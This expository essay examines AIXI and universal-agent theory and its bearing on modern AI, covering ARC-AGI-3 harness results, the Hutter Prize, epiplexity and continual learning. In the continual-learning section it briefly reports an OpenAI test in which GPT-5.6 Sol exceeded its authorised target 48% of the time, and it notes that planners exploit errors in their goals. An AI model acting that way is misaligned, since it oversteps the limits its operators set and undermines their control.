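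Suwandi introduced the mistake deliberately, but similar mistakes can arise by chance. Suppose all 1,024 sequences have a true success rate of 50% and the agent has tried each one 20 times. The sequence with the most successes has probably succeeded at least 17 times, so a planner that chooses it based on observed frequency predicts a success rate of 85% or more, when the true rate is 50%. Decision analysts call this overestimation the optimiser's curse.

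Underestimates can last longer than overestimates, because the planner may never try an underrated action, whereas trying an overrated one produces evidence against it. In another of Suwandi's examples, a safe action earns a reward half the time and an untried one would earn it 90% of the time, but the predictor gives the untried one only a 10% chance. If the training data contain only the safe action, the training error is exactly zero, but the planner still loses 0.4 per attempt on average by choosing the safe action.

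The remedy is to train on the actions the planner chooses. If ten lefts made up 1% of the attempts and the average extra loss were still 0.0008 bits, the bound on the error in the predicted value of ten lefts would fall from 0.52 to 0.16. Adding more kinds of task would not help if the agent behaved the same way in all of them. Reinforcement learning does some of this training, because the model learns from its own attempts, but a new round of planning may exploit a different error in the model's predictions.

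Small prediction errors don't change which plan is chosen if the best plan is clearly better than the others. Suppose it beats every other plan by at least 0.2, and no plan leads to any situation more than 100 times as often as that situation occurred in the training data. Then an average extra loss below about 0.0003 bits can't change the choice. These are worst-case results, and Suwandi states that none of them explains how a trained network behaves.

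### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test how well systems learn by interacting. It consists of 135 small games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal by acting and watching what happens. People with no preparation solved all the games, but the best AI model scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* (2026).

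The score measures efficiency as well as success. Each level's score is the squared ratio of the human action count to the model's, capped at 1. The human count comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that needs 100 actions where the human count is 10 therefore scores 1% on that level, and one that finished every level with 26% more actions than the human count would score about 63%. Internal reasoning doesn't count as an action.

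Scores rose quickly, from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with what ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) calls the Standard harness, and 99.9% with what it calls the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories so the model can reuse them.

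The network was the same in both tests, so the 37-point gap comes from the harness. AIXI conditions every prediction on its complete history, whereas a model that loses most of its earlier reasoning has to keep working out the same rules. Better memory mattered more than extra reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. On games Astra solved in both setups, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens.

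Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which many news reports compared, come from two different tests. Sol also scored higher when it kept its reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives Sol's score in OpenAI's own harness as 38.3%, although the title of OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) suggests a smaller, threefold gain on whatever games OpenAI compared.

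Designers can also build the solution into the harness. With a harness hand-designed for a known game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Chollet therefore rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use, if the report states the settings and the cost. By that standard, Astra's higher score fairly measures the whole system, and its lower score is better for comparing models.

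Astra appears to learn a model of its environment and plan with it, as AIXI does with programs. ARC Prize found that it wrote down the rules of a game as compact logical statements, invented its own shorthand for tracking them, and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

The ARC-AGI-3 format has been public since March, so developers may have trained their models on similar games. Results on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of puzzle games, give some reason to suspect this. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), Opus 5 improved much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way.

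Faisal (2026) reports the newest results, from December, in *ARC Prize 2026*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a provider adapter. Tufa Labs won a separate competition on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%, using a system that runs without an internet connection. The benchmark has little left to measure when a model can use its full memory.

### LeCun's objection

LeCun argues that predicting text one token at a time is the wrong foundation for an agent. In talks, he has supported this with a calculation. If each token has a probability $e$ of making an answer wrong, and later tokens cannot correct it, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. For $e=0.001$, that is 37% after 1,000 tokens and less than 0.005% after 10,000.

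The calculation is correct, but models can notice and repair mistakes. If a model repaired 99% of them, its chance of staying on course for 10,000 tokens would be about 90%. Systems that reason at length and check their work with tools have made this version of the objection hard to defend, though it still applies to irreversible actions.

LeCun's alternative is stronger than his calculation. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes an agent that learns a model of the world mostly by watching, predicts the results of possible sequences of actions, and picks the one that best meets its goals. The model would predict abstract features of a scene instead of every pixel, since nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move. In 2025 LeCun's group at Meta trained such a model, V-JEPA 2, on over a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings.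 It could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories absent from its training data.

Those tasks were simple, and language models have since become useful for far more kinds of work. LeCun's design is also closer to AIXI than a language model is, because it plans explicitly with a learned model. It therefore has Suwandi's problem, since its planner will search for action sequences that score well only because of errors in the model.

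### Sutton's objection

Sutton objects to where language models get their knowledge. He told Patel in 2025 that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, not what will happen, and that it has no goal in the world. In his view, there is no right action without a goal, so nothing that happens while people use the model can show that it acted wrongly. He and Silver argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) for agents that learn over years from the results of their own actions, with rewards based on measurable outcomes such as exam results or a user's heart rate.

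The usual reply is that imitating human text provides the first successes that reinforcement learning needs. Suppose a problem has one correct answer, 20 tokens long, and the vocabulary contains 50,000 tokens. A program that picks tokens at random would find the answer once in about $10^{94}$ attempts, while a model trained on human text might find it once in a hundred. Some text, such as laboratory reports and records of games, also describes the results of actions, so predicting it well requires some knowledge of consequences.

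This reply justifies imitation as a first stage. Sutton's objection has weakened since laboratories began training models on the results of the models' own attempts. It still applies to tasks whose results cannot be scored quickly and reliably, where systems depend heavily on human examples and judgements. It applies most clearly to what happens after training ends.

### Continual learning and robust planning

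Developers normally stop changing a model's weights before they release it. The model can still adapt to a conversation or a game, as ARC-AGI-3 shows, but what it learns there disappears unless the harness saves it as text. To improve over months as a new employee does, an agent with fixed weights has to rely on these notes, which store skills poorly.

Continuing to train the network causes a different problem. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to single-digit numbers and then to add two. As it learned the new sums, it lost the old ones, because both depended on the same weights. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old examples with the new ones reduces it, but requires storing the old data and training on them again.

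AIXI never forgets, because it keeps its whole history and only changes the weights of its hypotheses. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the theory of universal agents avoids the problem of forgetting by assuming a perfect Bayesian learner. Self-AIXI and AIQI therefore offer targets for continual learning but do not show how a neural network could retain what it learned.

Long tasks are also likely to lead an agent into situations that were rare in training. As Suwandi shows, the predictor can again make large errors there even when its average loss is tiny. If one training attempt in 10,000 reached a situation, an average loss of only 0.0001 bits allows a full bit of error there, enough for the predictor to assign a 50% probability to an outcome that is certain. The agent may then choose badly and end up in an even rarer situation.

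Suwandi's bounds also take the reward as given, and a planner can exploit a mistake in the goal as easily as one in the predictions. OpenAI tested whether its models would go beyond their authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the test after a known incident, so the result can't show how Astra would behave when a different kind of shortcut is available.

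## What the theory of ideal agents is useful for

No leading AI system runs a simplified version of AIXI's equation. But a theory can be useful without producing a working system, for example by defining what researchers are trying to build or showing how far a method could go. Supporters of AIXI claim it is useful in several such ways, and most of these claims can be checked against what researchers have done with the theory.

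### A definition of the goal

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hutter compared AIXI to definitions in physics, saying that people confused speed with acceleration and found energy mysterious until somebody defined these terms exactly. He also said that most proposed frameworks for AI leave out pieces that later turn out to be the hardest, whereas AIXI's definition is complete.

An exact definition of an ideal agent can expose the assumptions in other methods. Much of reinforcement learning assumes that the next observation depends only on the current one, and that an agent can recover from any mistake. AIXI needs neither. Hutter's counterexample to the assumption about recovery is a driver who looks away for a moment and suffers a permanent injury. He noted that theorists have done very little work on worlds with traps like this.

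No program can compute the Legg-Hutter score exactly, and laboratories track their progress with benchmarks instead. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence has had some influence on those benchmarks. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet discussed the definition and proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, using a formula based on program lengths. The paper also introduced the first ARC-AGI benchmark, but Chollet designed its puzzles by hand, and scoring them doesn't require the formula.

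### A limit on how fast anything can learn

Genewein and colleagues say the theory gives the maximum data efficiency of any intelligent system. No predictor has a lower total log loss than Solomonoff induction when the loss is averaged over all computable environments under the universal prior.

This limit applies to the average, not to each task. A program that always predicts 1 will beat Solomonoff induction on an endless sequence of ones, because the program has nothing to learn. The limit is also hard to use as a yardstick, because to measure how much data a language model wastes, a researcher would need to know the length of the shortest program that models human text.

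For some data, the limit is known but no practical learner can get near it. Suppose a 10,000-bit program, including a secret key, generates a billion bits that look random. Solomonoff induction would lose at most about 10,000 bits predicting them. If the generator is as secure as cryptographers believe good ones are, any learner that runs in a reasonable time will lose about a billion bits, 100,000 times as many. A limit that ignores computing time can therefore be almost useless for estimating what a real machine could learn.

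### The Hutter Prize

The most practical use of the theory is the Hutter Prize, a competition Hutter launched in 2006 to encourage people to develop intelligent compressors as a path to general intelligence. The idea, according to the prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, is that compression ratios can serve as measures of intelligence. Entrants originally had to compress 100 megabytes of Wikipedia without losing any data. In 2020 Hutter raised the amount to one gigabyte and the prize fund from €50,000 to €500,000.

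An entry's size includes the program that decompresses the file, so entrants gain nothing by hiding the text inside the program. A new record must be at least 1% smaller than the last, and an improvement of $x$% earns $x$% of the fund. Programs may use roughly one processor core, 10 gigabytes of memory and 50 hours.

As of April 2026, the Hutter Prize page *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* listed a record of 110,793,128 bytes, about a ninth of the original size. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set it in September 2024 with a program called fx2-cmix. Their result was 1.59% smaller than the previous record and earned them €7,950. The eight awards listed add up to €37,895, but the total at the top of the page, €29,945, leaves out the latest one.

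In *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2006), Matt Mahoney, who runs a related benchmark, argued for treating compression as a test of intelligence. He argued that ideal text compression would be equivalent to passing the Turing test. A perfect model of conversation would give each reply the probability that a person would make it, so a machine could imitate people by sampling from the model. Mahoney also cited Claude Shannon's 1950 estimate that written English contains about 1 bit of information per character.

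The record-holding program, fx2-cmix, now compresses the file to about 0.89 bits per character, but it can't hold a conversation. This shows that a program can compress text very well by exploiting spelling, grammar and formatting. It doesn't refute Mahoney, since his argument concerns ideal compression and a Wikipedia file contains a lot of repetitive markup that is easier to predict than prose. Some of the latest improvements are specific to this file. *fx2-cmix*, the program's documentation, describes a new order for the articles and a method for transforming Wikipedia's text before compression.

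Among language models, compression is a much better guide. In 2024 Yuzhen Huang and colleagues compared about 30 public models and found a correlation of around −0.95 between the bits a model needed per character and its average benchmark score. These models have similar designs, so the result doesn't extend to a program like fx2-cmix.

*Towards a Better Hutter Prize* calls the contest elegant but says it has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in 20 years. The essay attributes this to the rule that counts the size of the program. Even if a network could reproduce the file with no compressed data, it would have to fit into 110 megabytes to match the record. That leaves room for 55 million weights at 16 bits each, and GPT-3 has about 3,000 times as many. A model that is a terabyte larger and saves 0.01 bits per byte would need 800 terabytes of text to make up for its size.

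A network can avoid storing its weights by learning from the file while compressing it, because the decompressor can repeat the same training. But that takes more computation than the prize allows. Mahoney's benchmark uses the same file without the prize's hardware limits, and Tom's Hardware's *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* gives results from November 2026, which the table compares with the prize record.

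| Program | Total size | Hardware | Time to compress |
|---|---|---|---|
| fx2-cmix (prize record) | 110.8 MB | Within the prize's limits | Under 50 hours |
| NNCP v3.2 | 107.3 MB | One graphics processor | 67 hours |
| tufazip | 105.4 MB | Two Nvidia B200 graphics processors | 7.3 days |
| cmix-neif 2.0 | 89.4 MB | Four processor cores | 49 hours |

Tufazip, from Tufa Labs, has the best result of any program that relies only on a neural network. All 12 programs ranked above it combine a transformer with hand-built models. Sutton conceded that built-in knowledge helps at first, and it still helps when a program has only a gigabyte of text to learn from.

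In a discussion-group post, *Kaido Orav’s fx-cmix Wins 6911€ Hutter Prize Award!* (2024), James Bowery defends the contest's record by pointing out that its winners have predicted the next token since 2006. That is true, but it doesn't show that language models got the idea from them, since Shannon was already asking people to guess the next letter of a text around 1950.

*Towards a Better Hutter Prize* proposes replacing the prize with a contest that does not count a model's size. Entrants would predict future changes to Wikipedia, which no model could have memorised. Each would receive the current champion's predictions and score only for improving on them. The contest would keep Hutter's idea of measuring intelligence by prediction while allowing the large models that now predict best.

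### Influence on the systems now built

The theory's founders, Hutter and Legg, agree with Genewein and colleagues that it has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI. Hutter also told Fridman that AIXI is "completely useless from a practical point of view", although researchers can look to it when choosing a direction.

Legg took some of the theory's ideas into industry. According to the encyclopaedia article *Shane Legg*, he wrote his master's thesis on Solomonoff induction, and in the early 2000s he and Ben Goertzel popularised the term "artificial general intelligence". In a 2023 interview with Patel, he described large pretrained models as a kind of world model and said that creative problem-solving also requires search. AIXI has the same division between a predictor and a planner. This shows how the theory shaped Legg's thinking, but not that DeepMind's engineers needed it.

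Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who led its research while it developed GPT-3, explained learning from unlabelled data as compression in a 2023 talk. He described training a large network as a practical substitute for searching for the shortest program, and said he had worked out these ideas in 2016. If his account is accurate, Kolmogorov complexity gave at least one leading figure a reason to expect that prediction would work. Kolmogorov complexity is much older than AIXI, though, so this is evidence for the influence of the theory's foundations rather than of Hutter's agent.

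Genewein and colleagues develop this reason by combining two results. Self-AIXI and AIQI show that a good enough predictor can take over most of AIXI's planning, and training on log loss could in principle produce such a predictor. Together, these results suggest that scaling could bring much progress before reaching any fundamental barrier, though Genewein and colleagues call the arguments "neither complete nor conclusive".

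The timing weakens the case for calling this guidance, because Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on random programs in 2024, four years after GPT-3. A laboratory also can't use the argument to plan a training run, since it includes no estimate of how much data or computation a given ability would need. The argument is mainly useful for explaining why one network can adapt to so many tasks and for identifying when that ability should fail, such as when a task was very rare in training.

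### The comparison with thermodynamics

Genewein and colleagues suggest that AIXI may resemble thermodynamics, which doesn't immediately provide a recipe for a modern combustion engine. The comparison is partly fair, but thermodynamics has been much more useful to engineers than AIXI has to AI researchers.

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out the limit on how much of its heat an engine can turn into work. In modern terms, an engine that takes in heat at temperature $T_h$ and releases it at $T_c$ has an efficiency of at most

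$$1-\frac{T_c}{T_h},$$

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. For an engine running between 450 and 300 kelvin, the limit is 33%. If the engine reaches 15%, its designer knows that no improvement at those temperatures can do much more than double its output. The formula also suggests what to change, since raising the upper temperature to 600 kelvin lifts the limit to 50%.

In 1893 Rudolf Diesel published an engine design based on this theory, intended to follow Carnot's ideal cycle closely. The design didn't work as planned and he had to depart from it, but his engine of 1897 turned about 26% of its fuel's energy into work, more than twice the efficiency of most steam engines of the time.

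AIXI offers no such measurement. Nobody can calculate how far a trained network's predictions of human text are from those of Solomonoff induction, and the theory doesn't identify a quantity that engineers could adjust to close the gap. The nearest thing to Carnot's formula in AI is probably the scaling law, which engineers can use to estimate how far more computation could reduce the loss. But researchers found that law by measurement, and it applies only to a particular kind of network and collection of text.

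### Solving a problem with unlimited computation first

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave another defence of AIXI in 2015, using chess as his example. He argued that if researchers can't say how to solve a problem even with unlimited computation, they probably don't understand it, so they should work that out before worrying about efficiency.

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that a famous chess-playing automaton must contain a hidden person. He was right, but one of his reasons was that no machine could play chess, because a move doesn't follow from the previous one like a step in a calculation. Shannon's 1950 paper on computer chess showed that a machine could in principle calculate its moves with the minimax rule. But Shannon estimated that there are about $10^{120}$ possible games, so a machine that examined a million a second would need more than $10^{106}$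 years to examine them all.

He then reduced the calculation by designing the program to look only a few moves ahead and score the positions it reached. It would count 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small adjustments for factors like mobility. Later programmers found that they could skip many lines of play without changing the answer. Once one reply shows that a move is worse than an alternative, the program doesn't need to examine the other replies. With 35 legal moves per turn, looking eight turns ahead means examining about 2.3 trillion positions. In the best case, this shortcut reduces that to about 3 million.

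Chess is a favourable example because the machine is given the rules, whereas AIXI has to learn the rules of its environment. The sum over programs also has no comparable shortcut, since a program that nobody has run yet might have most of the weight. The argument therefore supports writing down the ideal, but it doesn't show that a good approximation will follow.

Critics object that limits on computation are essential to intelligence, so a theory without those limits is not a theory of intelligence. The AI researcher Pei Wang has long defined intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. Achille and Soatto (2025) make the objection precise in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*. If a program can check answers and has unlimited time, it can prove any provable theorem by trying every possible proof, without studying mathematics. They call such systems "savants"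 because the systems solve problems without insight.

The objection is correct for problems like these, but it leaves out that AIXI still has limited data. Unlimited computation doesn't reveal which door hides the tiger, so AIXI has to listen, remember and weigh the risk. The theory therefore describes how to use scarce information but not scarce computing time. Several researchers have recently tried to add a limit on computing time.

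### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, start from a puzzle about AlphaZero. The rules of chess and the training program are both short, so by Kolmogorov's measure the trained network contains very little information. Yet it has very many weights and plays better than any human. This result comes from assuming an observer who could instantly work out everything that follows from the rules.

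Their alternative is epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", which measures how much structure a learner with limited computing time can extract from data. Take all the models $P$ that run within a time limit $T$, and find the one that gives the shortest total description of the data $X$:

$$P^*=\arg\min_{P}\Bigl\{|P|+\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log_2P(X)\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

The first term is the length of the model in bits, and the second is the model's log loss on the data. The length of the best model, $|P^*|$, is the epiplexity. Its log loss on the data is the time-bounded entropy, which covers everything that looks random to this learner.

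Suppose the data are a million bits long and only four models fit the time limit. The figures are made up.

| Model | Length of model | Remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses every bit at random | almost 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Knows common words | 20,000 | 700,000 | 720,000 |
| Knows grammar and some facts | 100,000 | 560,000 | 660,000 |
| Memorises many passages | 300,000 | 500,000 | 800,000 |

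The third model has the lowest total, so the epiplexity is 100,000 bits. A million zeros would have an epiplexity near zero because a tiny model describes them. The output of a secure random-number generator would also have an epiplexity near zero, because no model that runs within the time limit can predict it better than guessing.

To estimate epiplexity, researchers can train a network and plot its loss. The area between the curve and its final level roughly measures how much the network has learned. If the loss starts 4 bits per token above its final level and falls in a straight line over a billion tokens, the area is 2 billion bits, or 250 megabytes. Finzi and colleagues also describe a more rigorous method, which adds up the differences between a teacher network's predictions and a student network's.

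Finzi and colleagues show that the order of data can matter a great deal to a limited learner, even though Kolmogorov complexity is almost the same whichever part comes first. For example, if each line of a file gives two large prime numbers and then their product, a network could learn to predict the product by multiplying. If the product comes first, predicting the primes means factoring it, which is far harder. In their experiments, some orderings made the training loss worse but increased epiplexity and improved performance on new kinds of task, so choosing an ordering by log loss alone would have led to worse performance on those tasks.

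The theory's main use in training is choosing data. Finzi and colleagues report that epiplexity helps to explain why training on text transfers to other tasks more widely than training on images, and why some methods of selecting text work. It also explains how artificial data can add something even when a short program generated them. The program has already done computation that the learner couldn't do itself. But epiplexity measures the amount of structure in data, not its relevance. A network might learn a lot from a complicated simulation and never need any of it, and Finzi and colleagues warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better results on a particular task.

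### Learning as time saved

Achille and Soatto measure what a learner gains in time. They consider tasks with a reliable way of checking answers, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. Levin search can solve any such task, but its running time doubles with every bit in the length of the best program for the job. Experience helps by making that program shorter to describe. If $h$ is a solution and $D$ is the training data, the greatest possible speed-up satisfies

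$$\log_2(\text{speed-up})=I(h:D),$$

where $I(h:D)$ is the algorithmic mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the data shortens the description of the solution.

For example, a Levin search that would have taken 36 million years to find a 60-bit program takes 17 minutes if training has already supplied 40 of those bits, perhaps as a library of useful routines.

They also prove that the logarithm of the speed-up can't exceed $K(q)$, the complexity of the process $q$ that generates both the tasks and the training data. They conclude that learning is most valuable when the world is complex, contrary to the usual view that simplicity helps a learner. If the data came from programs sampled from the universal prior, a universal solver would have nothing to learn. The networks Grau-Moya and colleagues trained on such data did learn something, but unlike Levin search, they didn't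 start with a preference for short programs.

The limit rarely matters in practice, because even a simple world could offer all the speed-up that anyone could use. A process that takes 400 bits to describe allows a speed-up of $2^{400}$, which is more than Lloyd's estimate of all the operations the universe could have performed.

The practical advice is to judge a system by its success per unit of time or computation, and to subtract a penalty for time from its reward. Suppose one model solves 90% of problems using 100,000 tokens each, and another solves 80% using 5,000. If the penalty is half a point per million tokens, the first model scores 0.85 and the second about 0.80. If it is two points, they score 0.70 and 0.79. The right balance depends on the user, so Achille and Soatto want users to be able to set the penalty when they run the model. Their theory doesn't cover tasks where the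 system must also learn what counts as a good answer, and they acknowledge that most real problems are like this.

### Agents inside a bigger world

A third group puts the limit in the environment. In 2024, Khurram Javed and Sutton proposed the big world hypothesis, that the world is always much larger than the agent, so an agent does best to keep adapting instead of settling on a fixed solution. Researchers usually test this by restricting an agent's memory or computation, but these restrictions are arbitrary and make it hard to study what happens as agents get larger.

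*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh et al., 2025) makes the agent part of its environment instead. One of its example environments is the Game of Life, an infinite grid in which each cell turns black or white according to its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The grid can imitate any computer, so a finite patch of it could run an agent. The rest of the grid is always larger than that patch, so the agent is limited relative to its environment, unlike AIXI.

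They propose that such an agent should maximise its interactivity, which is high when its future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past experience. If describing the agent's next 1,000 actions takes 600 bits without its history and 200 bits with it, its interactivity is roughly the difference, 400 bits. An agent that repeats one action scores almost nothing because its behaviour is too simple, and so does one that acts at random, because its history doesn't help predict its actions.

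Lewandowski and colleagues proved that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity, and that an agent that stops learning is never optimal by this measure. They built a version of the measure that a computer can calculate, using prediction error in place of program length, and tested neural networks on it. Ordinary deep networks struggled to sustain their interactivity. Deep linear networks, which leave out the nonlinear function that each unit normally applies to the sum of its inputs, did better as they grew.

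This result is surprising because a linear network can represent only straight-line relations between input and output, however many layers it has. It suggests that the functions that make networks powerful also make it harder for them to keep learning. The test could therefore help researchers compare methods of continual learning, one of the weaknesses that Genewein and colleagues identify in present models. It is less suitable as a goal for a working system, because interactivity doesn't depend on outside reward and an agent could score well by inventing increasingly elaborate but useless routines.
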